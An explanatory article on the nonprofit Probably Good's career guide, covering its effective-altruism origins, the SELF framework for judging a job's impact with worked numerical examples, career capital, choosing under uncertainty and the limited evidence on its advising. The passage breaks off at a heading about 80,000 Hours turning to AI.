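# Probably Good's career guide and its framework for career decisions

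## What the guide is and how it came about

The Probably Good career guide is a free online guide to choosing and finding work that does good. Its publisher, the nonprofit Probably Good, also runs a job board, a newsletter and a one-to-one advising service. The guide helps readers work out which career would let them do the most good, given what they value, what they can do and how they live, and how to get into it. *New guide for people interested in impactful careers* announced a new version in July 2025 for people at every stage, from those with no direction yet to those who have a plan but keep getting rejected.

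The guide grew out of effective altruism, a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In its founding announcement of November 2020, Probably Good made this its first principle, saying that it should never be content with "just doing good" and should keep looking for evidence about which careers do more. Someone who follows this principle can't settle for any decent job at a charity, because they have to ask whether working for another charity, or on another problem altogether, would do more good.

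Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a broad world problem that people can work on. Examples include global health, factory farming, climate change and AI safety, which is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People in the movement disagree about which cause areas deserve priority, and much of the disagreement is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to favour work on existential risks, which are events that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Somebody who gives more weight to people alive today may prefer to work on malaria or poverty.

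Another idea that applies within any cause area is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens because you took a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a clinic hires a doctor who treats 1,000 patients a year. If the clinic would otherwise have hired someone who treated 900, the new doctor's work there adds 100 patients, and if the post would have stayed empty, it adds all 1,000. (A fuller calculation would include what each doctor would have done elsewhere.) A speaker on the Clearer Thinking podcast recommends imagining that you had never existed and asking how the world would differ. Some people who try this realise that somebody else would have filled their role. Christians for Impact's *Marginal Impact* (2024), an article that draws heavily on one of Probably Good's own, similarly warns people who join large and exciting movements that a movement's total achievement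 is a poor guide to what one more person adds to it.

Probably Good (2026) reported in *We grew ~10x last year* that since late 2024 it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their career plans. A reader asked how it separated these changes from ones that would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe what people would have done otherwise, and the organisation replied that it asks them how likely they were to make the change without its services, then considers their written comments and which services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress". The figures also cover all of the organisation's work, including advising, so they cannot isolate the effect of reading the guide.

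### The gap the founders saw

Two brothers, Omer and Sella Nevo, founded Probably Good. They had given career advice locally for several years and had helped to found Effective Altruism Israel. Omer had co-founded and run a startup, and Sella led Google's flood forecasting project. Their field already had a dominant organisation, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the number of hours in a typical career. After 80,000 Hours published a post about the gaps it saw in career advice, the brothers asked it how a new organisation could fill some of them. They wanted a "more generalist" adviser that did not favour particular cause areas and could serve people who did not fit the priorities of 80,000 Hours.

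In a planning document on its expected impact, Probably Good grouped people seeking career advice by the cause they wanted to work on. People with longtermist goals were "fairly well served" by 80,000 Hours, and another new organisation, Animal Advocacy Careers, had begun to advise people who wanted to help animals through advocacy. For global poverty and health, broader animal welfare work, climate change, mental health or scientific research, the founders found little guidance, and most of it was shallow because no organisation focused on producing it. They also thought that existing advice suited only a narrow range of circumstances. People in mid-career or already committed to a profession might find nothing useful in it, even if they agreed with all its judgements about causes.

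The founders had some evidence of demand. Probably Good noted in a second planning document, on its short-term plans, that 80,000 Hours had received hundreds more advising requests in the previous year than it could handle and had a queue several months long. 80,000 Hours had also stopped updating many of its career profiles, which people kept reading despite warnings that the information was out of date. This shows that people wanted career advice from within effective altruism, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted a different kind, since some of those in the queue may have wanted exactly what 80,000 Hours offered.

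The founders meant agnosticism in a limited sense. Where a recommendation depends on an unresolved philosophical or empirical question, Probably Good committed to pointing out which assumptions make a career promising and which do not. It did not intend to be agnostic where good empirical evidence exists or where the relevant experts agree. Readers who care mostly about the present generation or mostly about the distant future could therefore expect advice that fits their values, but readers who doubt that vaccines work presumably could not expect advice that accommodates that doubt. The founders also considered making the organization a "router", which would help people with a first decision and then refer them to specialists.

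The founders argued for accepting many causes partly on the basis of moral uncertainty, meaning that they did not know which moral view is correct. Given that uncertainty, Probably Good thought it plausible that work in all these areas is "incredibly important". In the same planning document, the founders also made an argument about recruitment. More than half of the respondents to a 2018 survey of effective altruists had named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Career advice was evidently a common way into the movement, and people who disagreed with the movement's prevailing views might be put off when they first encountered it. The founders hoped that some readers would begin with an easier career change, or with a cause they already cared about, and over time consider changes with still higher impact.

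These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the causes are all plausibly vital, a person who settles on climate change has made a reasonable choice and needs no further persuading. If climate change is a first step for someone who is not yet ready to choose between causes impartially, the adviser hopes to lead them to that choice later. The evidence for this "foot in the door" approach was also thin. The founders observed that most local effective altruism groups take an open, agnostic line and also do most of the direct outreach. They took this as a sign that the approach works, but groups can adopt a method for other reasons. The founders seem to have known that the position needed work, since the first open question in their announcement was how to define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview.

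The liveliest argument in the comments on the announcement was about the name. One commenter thought that "Probably Good" gave no hint of careers and suggested a lack of ambition. One of the founders replied that he worried more about readers trusting the advice too much. He said that 80,000 Hours had stated its uncertainty clearly and repeatedly without the desired effect, and that in his own advising sessions he had found expectations very hard to correct after half an hour. He admitted that this was far from strong evidence. The organisation kept the name, which is a fair indication of how much confidence the founders wanted readers to place in their recommendations.

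### From a test website to the current guide

Probably Good published the guide in stages. Early in 2021, three months after the announcement, it opened a preliminary website with the beginning of the guide and two career profiles, one on founding nonprofits and one on development economics. The founders described the site as a minimal viable product that was "not even viable yet" and mainly wanted criticism. About six months later, a second version added two more profiles, introductions to ten core concepts and, according to Probably Good, four chapters. Probably Good still believed that the vast majority of people should start with 80,000 Hours. It recommended its own site as a first introduction only to people with a specific reason to hesitate about 80,000 Hours, such as an aversion to longtermism.

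In July 2022 Probably Good published the first two chapters on its SELF framework, a set of four factors for judging the impact of a particular job. The organisation did not claim much originality for the framework and said it drew on research by 80,000 Hours and other effective altruists. It wanted a method that people unfamiliar with those ideas could use. In May 2023 Probably Good announced that the guide was complete. It had also restructured the text into what it called a "full end-to-end guide", which took readers from thinking about an impactful career to pursuing one.

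The complete guide takes hours to read, so in April 2024 Probably Good released a "core advice series" for people with less than an hour to spare. Its seven articles, each about five minutes long, summarise the most important ideas of the long guide. *New core career advice series from Probably Good!* (Probably Good, 2024) lists three of the topics: taking a scale-sensitive approach to helping others (one that considers how many people an action helps, and how much), comparing specific job opportunities, and exploring and prioritising causes. The series introduced newcomers to the advice, and the long guide remained available for readers who wanted more detail.

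Probably Good introduced its "new guide" of July 2025 as "a significantly revised version of our career guide", so it replaces the guide completed in 2023. It has eight chapters. For readers in a hurry, the organisation offers a separate summary, emailed in instalments.

The revision also gives considerable space to how to get hired, which the founding documents barely touched. The announcement mentions four topics: matching one's motivations to good opportunities, developing hypotheses about one's career, applying in a way that improves the odds, and diagnosing what has gone wrong in a job hunt. The last two are for people who have already decided which work is valuable but cannot find an employer. Probably Good had already published a separate series on getting hired in March 2025, and its *New guides on how to actually get a job* promised major improvements to existing material in the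 following months. The change makes sense in terms of counterfactual impact, since even a well-reasoned career plan helps no one until the person can carry it out.

The eight-chapter version was still current in May 2026. Probably Good had announced no later edition on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and wrote that month that it had overhauled its key content and turned to expanding its newsletter. By then the founders had moved to a newly established board, and Itamar Shatz, formerly the head of growth, was running the organisation. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave one grant to enlarge the team and sustain its work for 18 months, according to Probably Good, and another in late 2024 to expand its services.

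### Three questions

BetterEvaluation's *Career guide*, a summary on a website about evaluation methods, divides Probably Good's guide into three parts, each built around a question. The summary is undated, but its account of the third part doesn't mention applications or rejections, which suggests that it describes the guide as it was before July 2025. The three questions are best read as an outline of Probably Good's framework rather than of the guide's current eight chapters.

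The first question is "What does it mean to make an impact?" Before comparing any jobs, readers reflect on their values and motivations, look at global problems, and learn how a career can help solve them. This part also introduces cause prioritisation, the practice of comparing world problems to decide which to work on. It is practical to start here because the answers affect how people compare jobs. For example, two people who disagree about whether animals matter as much as humans will rank the same vacancies differently, however much they know about them.

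In the second part, the reader turns from problems to particular roles and considers the question "What does an impactful career look like?" BetterEvaluation lists three things to assess: how significant the problem is, how much leverage the role offers, and how well the person would fit it. The SELF framework adds a fourth, the efficacy of the job's method for addressing the problem. The reader also considers career capital, the skills, experience and connections that increase what a person can do later. A job that does little immediate good may therefore still be a sensible choice for someone at the start of a career.

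The last question, "How can you apply this to your life?", is about action. The reader looks for opportunities and evaluates them, sets goals, and uses a structured process to make the decision, with exercises along the way. None of this requires certainty about the right career. A reader who cannot yet choose between two paths can explore a role in one of them, find out what was unclear, and then decide on the next step.

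## Values, world problems and the impact of a job

### Why values come first

Evidence about hens and malaria can't settle how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's. An adviser who ranks world problems therefore has to use either the reader's judgement or the adviser's own. At its launch, Probably Good promised to advise each person based on "their values, personal circumstances, and motivations", and to accept a wide range of preferences as long as they were consistent with its principles. That condition rules out some preferences, because the first principle is to do as much good as possible. A reader may decide that animals count for very little, but Probably Good would still want that reader to seek the work that helps people most.

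A small calculation shows how far one value judgement can move the answer. Take two invented jobs. A year's work in the first prevents enough malaria to give people 50 extra years of healthy life between them. A year's work in the second keeps 5,000 hens out of cages for a year. To compare the two, a reader has to decide what it is worth to spare one hen a year in a cage, as a fraction of one healthy year of human life. At a fraction of 1/20, the hens come to 250 healthy years, and the second job does five times as much good as the first. At 1/1,000 they come to only 5, and the malaria job does ten times as much. The tipping point is 1/100. Readers on either side of it will choose different jobs. (The fraction isn't purely a matter of values, since it depends partly on what hens can feel, so research might narrow the disagreement.)

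Judgements about future people can have an even larger effect. In the talk *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Will MacAskill says that about eight billion people are alive today and that, even on conservative estimates, future people would outnumber them by thousands or even millions to one. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only people alive today count, the project saves about 8,000 lives in expectation (the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). If future people count equally and outnumber the living by a thousand to one, the figure is about eight million.

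Even 8,000 lives would be an extraordinary result for one project, so a reader who cares only about the present generation might still want to work on extinction risks. 80,000 Hours' *How to compare global problems for yourself* similarly argues that people with all moral views have more reason to work on existential risks than they normally realise. But the 8,000 figure depends entirely on the assumption that the project lowers the risk by one in a million. That is hard to check, and views about the worth of future people have no bearing on whether it is true.

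Many readers won't have settled on a fraction for the hens, and one response is to average the fractions they find plausible. Someone who gives even odds to 1/20 and 1/1,000 has an average of about 1/39, which makes the hens worth roughly 128 healthy years and puts the second job ahead. But the larger fraction supplies nearly all of that average, so the result depends on a view the reader only half believes. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving avoids this through what it calls worldview diversification. It divides its money among several approaches to doing good, each based on a different set of moral priorities and beliefs about the world. A person with one career can do much less of this. They can work on one problem and donate to another, or change fields after ten years, but at any given time most of their working hours go to a single job.

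### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Readers who have some idea of what they value can start to compare problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that the choice of problem may be the biggest single influence on how much good a career does. Effective altruists usually compare problems using three criteria. Scale, which some writers call importance, is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little effort and money other people already put into it. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress additional effort would bring.

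Holden Karnofsky developed this approach around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference article named after the initials of importance, tractability and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version, which 80,000 Hours adopted. The EA Forum article sets out its terms as ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
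- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Values enter only through the term "good done" in the first ratio. The other two ratios are factual, so readers with very different values could agree on estimates of them.

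In an invented example, solving 1% of problem P would give people 10,000 healthy years of life, and a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of it. If 500 people work on P, one more is an increase of 0.2%, and would add 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 200 healthy years. Problem Q is ten times as large and equally tractable, but 50,000 people already work on it, so one more is an increase of 0.002%. That person would add 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.002, or 20 healthy years, a tenth of what they would add by working on P.

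This result assumes that P and Q are equally tractable, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. It means that a 1% increase in effort solves the same share of a problem whether 500 people or 50,000 are working on it, so each newcomer adds less as the field grows. That is plausible where the first people to join take the easiest tasks, but wrong for a vaccine trial that needs 100 staff to run at all, where the tenth person may add nothing and the hundredth a great deal. *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists prize neglected problems with very little justification, and that the definitions 80,000 Hours uses give neglectedness too much weight. The example of P and Q supports at least part of this objection, since crowding alone reduced the value of working on Q by a factor of 100. Anyone who relies on neglectedness that heavily needs a reason to think that returns in the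 field really fall so fast.

*Effective Altruism*, an essay on the three criteria from the blog Thing of Things, explains that the framework is really an equation, although it looks like a list. Hardly anyone tries to solve the equation, because exact figures for tractability and neglectedness are rarely available. 80,000 Hours itself describes the criteria as a rough guide and says many relevant considerations don't fit naturally into them.

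Jason Crawford (2024), writing on his blog about progress, raised two further difficulties that matter more to someone choosing a job than to a funder. The first is that a crowded field may still need a newcomer with a different background or higher standards if everyone in it is using the wrong approach. The second is that the criteria are impersonal. Crawford thought this might suit managing a portfolio, which was their original purpose, but a person choosing a career has to find work that fits their own talents and passions. Someone who decides to work on malaria may be bad at every malaria job available, whereas a grant-maker can look for people who are good at that work.

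### The four SELF factors

Probably Good's SELF framework deals with both of Crawford's difficulties, because it applies to particular roles and has separate factors for the method and the person. To see how the four factors differ, suppose a reader wants to work on malaria.

Problem significance is how much the problem matters. It is the same for everyone who works on malaria, whether they develop vaccines or answer the phone at a charity. The reader's values affect this factor more directly than any other.

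Method efficacy is how well a particular way of tackling the problem works. A charity might put up posters about mosquitoes in villages where everyone already knows the danger but few can afford a bed net. The problem is very serious, but the posters would do almost nothing about it. A second charity that hands out nets in the same villages would have the same problem significance and much higher efficacy.

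Role leverage is how much a particular job allows someone to add to the work. At the charity with the nets, a logistics manager may determine whether deliveries arrive before the rainy season, while a fourth analyst may spend the year checking figures that three colleagues have already checked. Both work on a significant problem with a strong method, but the analyst adds very little. Counterfactual impact also fits naturally under leverage. Crediting the doctor in the earlier example with all 1,000 patients, instead of the extra 100, would overstate the post's leverage tenfold.

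Personal fit is how well a person suits the job, and the next section covers how to estimate it. Fit is hardest to distinguish from leverage, since a talented person achieves more in almost any job. 80,000 Hours made a similar distinction in its own advice, defining a role's impact as the extent to which it gives someone opportunities to do good, and fit as the extent to which that person could take advantage of them. On that reading, the logistics manager's power over deliveries is leverage, because anyone in the job would have it, while the reader's ability to run a supply chain well is fit.

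A practical way to tell efficacy, leverage and fit apart is to change one thing at a time. If the reader moves from posters to nets, efficacy changes. If they move from the analyst's desk to the logistics office in the same charity, leverage changes, and fit may well change too. If a friend takes the job in their place, only fit changes.

Without such a test, it is easy to count the same fact twice. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the informal version of its framework for comparing problems could lead to double counting, and readers who combine that framework with SELF run the same risk. For example, someone might score malaria highly as a problem partly because bed nets make it tractable, then give the nets a high score for efficacy, counting their effectiveness twice. It is safer to use significance only for the size of the problem and to consider what works under efficacy.

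### Multiplying the factors

When Probably Good announced SELF, it named the four factors but gave no formula. Multiplication is the obvious way to combine them:

impact = problem significance × method efficacy × role leverage × personal fit

The argument for multiplying is that each factor scales the effect of the others. Someone who is twice as good at distributing nets gets twice as many nets to people, which does more good if the nets work and malaria is an important problem. 80,000 Hours similarly wrote that a role's impact and personal fit "roughly multiply", so a person who is twice as good at the job has twice the impact. If the scores were added instead, a brilliant employee in a powerful post at the charity with the posters would get a fairly high total despite achieving nothing.

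The following example is invented, as are all its scores.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem significance | 10 | 3 |
| Method efficacy | 2 | 3 |
| Role leverage | 1 | 2 |
| Personal fit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 10 | 27 |

Job A is on a problem that the reader considers more than three times as significant as job B's, but B has a much higher total because it is better in every other respect. A's other three scores multiply to 1 and B's multiply to 9, so A overtakes B only if its problem is more than nine times as significant. A's problem score would then have to be above 27, which is B's total.

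Reasonable people can easily disagree by that much. The two fractions in the example of the hens differed by a factor of 50, and counting future people multiplied the value of the extinction project by about a thousand. If A were a job in animal welfare and B a job in human health, a reader could accept every other score in the table and still reverse the ranking by changing one disputed number. This is a good reason for Probably Good to begin with values, and for readers to distrust a total that doesn't show which scores are in dispute.

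A deeper weakness is that the scores have no natural units. In the quantitative version of scale, neglectedness and tractability, each term is a ratio of measurable things, and the product is an amount of good per person or dollar. A significance score of 10 in SELF doesn't correspond to any measurable amount. If it means only that A's problem is near the top of the list, a score of 100 would mean the same thing, and job A would then win easily. People who rate things out of ten also tend to squeeze enormous differences into a narrow range. They might give one problem a 9 and another a 3 when the first is a thousand times larger, and the formula would treat it as three times larger. Readers could fix this by estimating real quantities, such as healthy years gained per net delivered and extra nets delivered by each role, but few job-seekers have such figures.

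Multiplying the scores also compounds small errors in them. If each of the four scores is typically too high or too low by a factor of three, and all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the product is about ninefold. B's total is only 2.7 times A's, so a single mistake can erase its lead. If the leverage of job A is really 3 where the reader put 1, A's total rises to 30 and exceeds B's.

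A score near zero lowers the total the most. Sometimes it should, as with the posters, because talent can't make up for a method that doesn't work. But a low score can also come from ignorance. A student who has never managed anyone might rate their fit for a management job at 0.1 when 1 would be fair, which cuts the total to a tenth of what it should be. The formula also handles harm badly. If a method makes the problem worse, its efficacy should be negative, and high leverage and excellent fit then make the job more harmful. A reader who scores every factor from 1 to 10 can't record this.

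The factors may also be correlated. Leverage and fit are likely to go together, because employers tend to give more responsibility to people who do well. Suppose a reader thinks each is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Multiplying their averages gives 2 × 2 = 4, which is the right expected value if the two are independent, since the products 1, 3, 3 and 9 are then equally likely. If they always move together, the product is either 1 or 9, and the average is 5. If they always move in opposite directions, the product is always 3. Factors can also move in opposite directions in practice, for example when a method is so well proven that it has attracted plenty of capable staff and one more adds little. Multiplying best guesses can therefore overrate some jobs and underrate others, even when every guess is right on average.

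### SELF as a checklist

The four factors are still worth considering despite these objections. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework* concedes that nobody will ever measure a career's impact precisely, but argues that a framework is still needed because some options are obviously better than others and readers need some way to decide what to look at. Probably Good seems to use SELF for much the same reason. In May 2025 it described SELF as a practical tool for comparing specific career paths, and offered a workshop in which people at any career stage would apply it to their own options through structured discussion.

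As a checklist, SELF is most useful for finding a weak point that someone has overlooked out of enthusiasm. A person drawn to a famous cause may never have asked whether the charity's method works. Others may be impressed by a charity's results without having asked what one more employee would add. Answering these questions one at a time is also easier than guessing a job's total impact, and a friend or adviser who knows the field can correct one answer without disputing the rest.

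Some comparisons don't depend on the units. Suppose a third job, C, is on the same problem as B and suits the reader equally well, but has a weaker method and less leverage. The reader can tell that B is better than C without multiplying any scores. Comparisons like this can shorten a long list of vacancies considerably.

The four factors don't settle the choice between A and B, since A addresses the more significant problem and B is ahead on the other three factors. The reader has to judge whether the difference between the problems outweighs B's lead, but can see which parts of that judgement are open to investigation. A conversation with a current employee might show that job A has more leverage than its title suggests, and a published evaluation might lower the score for B's method. If the disagreement is about how much a hen or a future person counts, further research on the two jobs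 won't resolve it.

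## Career capital, personal fit and choosing under uncertainty

### Impact now or a better position later

The SELF factors describe the good a job does while someone holds it. A job can also add to that person's career capital, the skills, experience and connections that help them do more later. Christians for Impact's *Career Capital* (2024), adapted from Probably Good's entry on the subject, also counts credentials and savings. Credentials, such as a degree or a well-known former employer, can lead to more opportunities than the skills they are evidence of. Savings let people take work that pays badly or might fail, such as starting a charity.

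Building career capital often means doing less good now. Christians for Impact argue that this matters little early in a career, because beginners have few specialised skills to offer and any improvement benefits decades of later work. Suppose a graduate with 40 working years ahead would do one unit of good a year at an animal charity. If she first spends two years at a firm where she does no good, she has 38 years left, and she does more good overall if the firm makes her more than 2/38, or about 5%, more effective in each of them. Someone with ten working years left would need an improvement of more than 25%.

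The graduate would also learn something at the charity, so a 5% improvement is harder to achieve than it sounds. In a critique of career capital, Kayode Adekoya, Lynn Tan and Michael B. point out that people can gain it and do good in the same job, so what matters is how much more of it one option offers than another. If two years at the charity would make her 10% more effective, the firm has to make her about 15% more effective to break even. They also object that career capital has no well-defined unit and that its later effects are hard to measure, so she has to guess both percentages.

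The guess is hardest when the firm is prestigious and the work is irrelevant. At a famous consultancy, for example, she might spend two years advising airlines on ticket prices. She would learn little that helps hens, but she would gain a credential, some connections and probably some savings. Christians for Impact class experience at a well-known company as flexible capital, meaning it is useful in many fields, and consider it safer for people who haven't settled on a cause. This graduate has settled on one, so specialised experience is likely to be worth more to her. 80,000 Hours used to recommend flexible capital to people who were uncertain about their careers, but it had moved away from that emphasis by 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Career capital*.

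Prestige may also impress her future employers less than she expects. A November 2025 Probably Good post on fit in job applications compares a recent graduate who did well in a three-month internship at a startup with a director who has spent 20 years at large corporations. Both are applying for an entry-level operations job at a similar startup. Probably Good considers the director clearly the weaker candidate, because an employer would wonder whether the director wanted basic hands-on work or would soon leave. An animal charity might have similar doubts about a consultant.

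She might also never leave the consultancy. If there is a 30% chance that she stays for good and does nothing for animals, working there has to make her about 50% more effective to do as much good as choosing the charity, even if the charity would have taught her nothing.

Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes Keyur Doolabh, an emergency doctor in Australia who considered management consulting to build career capital and donate more. An adviser at High Impact Medicine, an organisation for doctors and medical students, steered him away from it. He joined a training programme for charity founders and in 2023 co-founded a charity that works on syphilis in pregnancy. He predicts that it will save about 5,500 lives in the Philippines over five years. One success can't show that consulting is usually a mistake, but he evidently didn't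 need a consulting credential to get into the programme.

The graduate can check this before she accepts the offer by naming a later job she thinks the consultancy would help her get and asking people who hire for that job. If they agree, the two years may be worth it. If they would hire her now, or would prefer that she spend two years at a charity, prestige alone is a poor reason to accept.

### Ability, motivation and personal needs

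In its November 2025 post, Probably Good defines personal fit as how well someone's experience, qualifications and preferences match a role. The definition covers at least three things worth estimating separately: whether someone could do the work well, whether they would want to keep doing it, and whether the job is compatible with the rest of their life.

Probably Good's post on getting hired concentrates on fit as an employer sees it. It advises applicants to show aptitude, a match with the team's culture, and excitement about the particular role. Aptitude includes being able to learn what the job requires within a reasonable time, so a missing skill need not rule anyone out. Someone judging a job's impact needs to estimate how well they would actually do it, which is different from how an employer sees them, since a better cover letter can improve an employer's opinion of a candidate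 without making them better at the job.

Application results still provide some evidence about ability. Probably Good suggests that job-seekers review their results after a set amount of effort, such as 30 applications or 50 hours. People who regularly pass the first stage but fail the work test probably need to get better at work tests. People who never pass the first stage may need to rewrite their applications, build up their skills or try other kinds of role. One rejection is very weak evidence, because hiring is competitive and partly a matter of luck.

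It is easy to misjudge how motivating a job will be, because people usually learn about a subject before they do the work. Matthew Coleman has a PhD in psychology and runs Giving Multiplier, a platform that matches donations to effective charities. In an interview with Probably Good, he recommended asking whether you would want to do the job's actual tasks "when you wake up on a random Tuesday in February". He said someone can find neuroscience fascinating and still not want to spend much of every week running brain-imaging sessions. He thought a good fit needed both an interesting topic and tolerable daily work.

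Personal needs include pay, location, hours and the right to work in a country. Shortform's *Find a Career That Makes a Difference* (2024) briefly notes that the guide's chapter on personal fit recommends that readers check that a job meets their needs and respects their boundaries, and reflect on their underlying motivations. Probably Good's founders expected such needs to limit which careers people would consider. Their planning document gives the example of someone who would suit a high-impact path but isn't yet willing to move abroad for it.

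Ability and motivation can't make up for unmet needs, so a single score for fit can be misleading. A brilliant and enthusiastic candidate who can't pay the rent on the salary will have to leave. It makes more sense to set minimum conditions for pay and location, drop the jobs that fail them, and only then estimate ability and motivation. These conditions can change. A year's savings might make a lower salary bearable, which is one way that career capital improves fit.

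### From options to a decision

To take an invented example, a statistics teacher wants to improve schooling in poor countries. She looks for options on job boards and by talking to people in the field, then drops the jobs that don't meet her needs. That leaves training teachers for a charity or analysing education policy for a research institute.

She is fairly sure that the training job would do 40 units of good. The policy job would do 60 if she turned out to be good at it and 10 if she didn't, and she thinks these are equally likely. Its expected value is therefore 35, so if she had to choose today she would take the training job.

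Her ability as an analyst is uncertain and could change this ranking, so it is worth investigating. If a test always gave the right answer, she would take the policy job half the time, for 60 units, and the training job the other half, for 40. That averages 50, which is 10 more than she would get by choosing now. A test that is right 80% of the time would add 5, but one that is right 60% of the time would add nothing, because even after a good result the policy job would be worth only 40 on average, the same as the training job. If the policy job were worth at most 38 units however good she was, a test of her ability would not be worth taking.

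As a small test, the teacher could spend two weekends analysing a public dataset and ask a working analyst to criticise the result. *How to make career decisions and have impact*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends tests whose results are uncertain, since people are unlikely to learn much from a result they can predict. When the main doubt is whether an employer would make an offer, the post advises simply applying. She could apply for both jobs while she works on the dataset.

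The teacher then chooses a path and sets a date to review her choice. In *How to make your career plan*, 80,000 Hours suggests a review within 6 to 24 months and a temporary fallback in case everything goes wrong. She might look again after a year and return to the classroom if neither path has worked out.

Judging by the BetterEvaluation summary, Probably Good's guide covers most of this sequence, from finding options to reducing uncertainties. The summary doesn't mention a review date or a rule for identifying which uncertainties could change the ranking. The closest thing to a review in Probably Good's November 2025 post is the check on a job hunt after 30 applications or 50 hours, well before anyone could judge a career.

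### Three kinds of uncertainty

The teacher would learn something about herself from the two weekends, but she is also uncertain about facts and about morality. One factual question is whether the charity's training helps pupils learn more. One moral question is how much improving schooling matters compared with saving lives or sparing animals pain.

Trial projects are best at reducing uncertainty about oneself, though they can mislead. A first attempt reflects a beginner's current skill more than the skill they would have after two years of practice, and novelty can make dull work seem pleasant for a weekend. Longer trials in more than one setting are more informative. Coleman loved working in a very small research lab as an undergraduate. Before starting his PhD, he managed an unusually large one, where he saw the grant applications and hiring as well as the research, and found that he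 still enjoyed the work.

A trial can also answer some factual questions about the job, such as how much freedom an analyst has or whether ministries ever ask for the institute's reports. It can't show whether the charity's method works. If the teacher trained 20 other teachers and their pupils' marks rose, she wouldn't know whether the marks would have risen anyway. To find out, she needs research comparing many schools with and without the training.

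Moral uncertainty is the hardest to reduce in this way. Someone who volunteers at a hen sanctuary may come to care much more about hens, but people often grow fond of whatever they spend time on, so this is weak evidence that hens matter more than the volunteer had thought. Volunteers may also learn how hens behave when hurt, which could reasonably affect their moral judgement. Someone who remains undecided can look for work that seems valuable on several moral views, or build skills that several causes need, such as statistics, which is useful in both malaria research and animal welfare.

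### Evidence on the guide and the advising service

Probably Good also helps people with these decisions through one-to-one advising, which it relaunched in April 2025 with help from 80,000 Hours and opened to people at all career stages. Probably Good reported in *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* that it had roughly doubled its capacity by November.

The main evidence that this approach works is an internal assessment, highlights of which Probably Good published in May 2026. Besides the career changes mentioned earlier, the organisation counted more than 500 advising calls and more than 380 people who had together taken 1,100 "positive career actions", such as volunteering, donating or attending an event. It described its 85 moves into impactful careers as 17 times the figure for its previous evaluation period, which implies only about five moves then. Growth from such a small base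 is weak evidence of the quality of the advice, especially as the organisation had rebuilt its advising service and hired two advisers in the meantime.

The highlights don't include how many people Probably Good asked about their careers, how many replied, or how it decided whether a career was impactful. They also don't show how many of the 85 had read the guide or spoken to an adviser, so dividing 85 by 500 calls wouldn't give a success rate.

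The rest of the evidence is mostly individual stories. A commenter on the November 2025 announcement called the advising "uniquely thorough and tailored". In *Why you should apply for career advising*, a user of Probably Good's service wrote that advising programmes had taken them from unmotivated to having a clearer plan. Both describe how people felt after the advice, and a clear plan can still be a bad one. People who found the calls useless also have less reason to write about them.

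Coefficient Giving reports that Miri Muntean read Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship in late 2021, while working as a consultant. She credits the organisation's resources with helping her decide to apply to a programme for charity founders, and she went on to co-found a nonprofit that improves access to contraceptives in Nigeria. The nonprofit expects its work there to save more than 100 lives in a year. If she would otherwise have stayed in consulting, Probably Good deserves some credit for a large effect. But she already wanted to be an entrepreneur, and the programme gave her training and a seed grant, so nobody can say how much of the result depended on what she read. Her case also doesn't test the general career guide, because it concerns a guide to one career path.

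Coefficient Giving isn't a disinterested source either, because it funds Probably Good. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended a grant of $2 million over two years (*Probably Good General Support 2024*). It acknowledges that career advice is harder to evaluate than most of what it funds, and that the effects of a career change can take years to become clear.

Neither organisation seems to have published a comparison with similar people who didn't get the advice. Without one, we can't tell from the reported changes whether the advice improved people's careers, since people who seek career advice are often about to change jobs anyway. Probably Good could run such a comparison by offering calls to a random half of suitable applicants immediately and to the rest a year later. Suppose 20% of applicants would move into impactful work within the year without a call, and 30% with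 one. A trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Probably Good has already held more calls than such a trial would require.

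## AI safety among the causes, and the difference from 80,000 Hours

### One cause among several

Probably Good covers AI safety as one cause among several. On 3 April 2025 it announced an introduction to AI safety and a profile of careers in AI safety and governance. The announcement, *From biosecurity to mental health*, also introduced overviews of biosecurity, mental health and economic growth, without ranking the causes by importance. An overview of farmed animal welfare followed in February 2026. Probably Good (2026) called farmed animal welfare "one of the most important cause areas out there".

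The cause pages are separate from the guide's chapters. In one update, Probably Good listed a guide chapter on method efficacy, a profile of global health and development, and two pages on core concepts as separate items. The chapters explain how to compare problems and jobs, while the cause pages describe particular problems, so a new cause page gives readers another option without changing the guide's method for choosing.

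On 26 May 2026 Probably Good announced an article on problems that advanced AI might cause besides the familiar safety ones. It wrote that AI systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade". The article draws on work by Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies how AI could affect society. One topic is a sudden acceleration in technology. Probably Good compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without knowing beforehand which ones are dangerous. Most inventions, such as vaccines, have been good for humanity, but a few, such as nuclear technology, can be very harmful. Advanced AI could tip the urn over and spill thousands of balls before anyone has time to examine them. The article also discusses people's growing reliance on AI for information, the risk that some group uses AI to entrench its power or values, and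 whether AI systems might be sentient.

Probably Good evidently doesn't think that advanced AI is too remote to matter, so its reasons for not putting AI first must lie elsewhere.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

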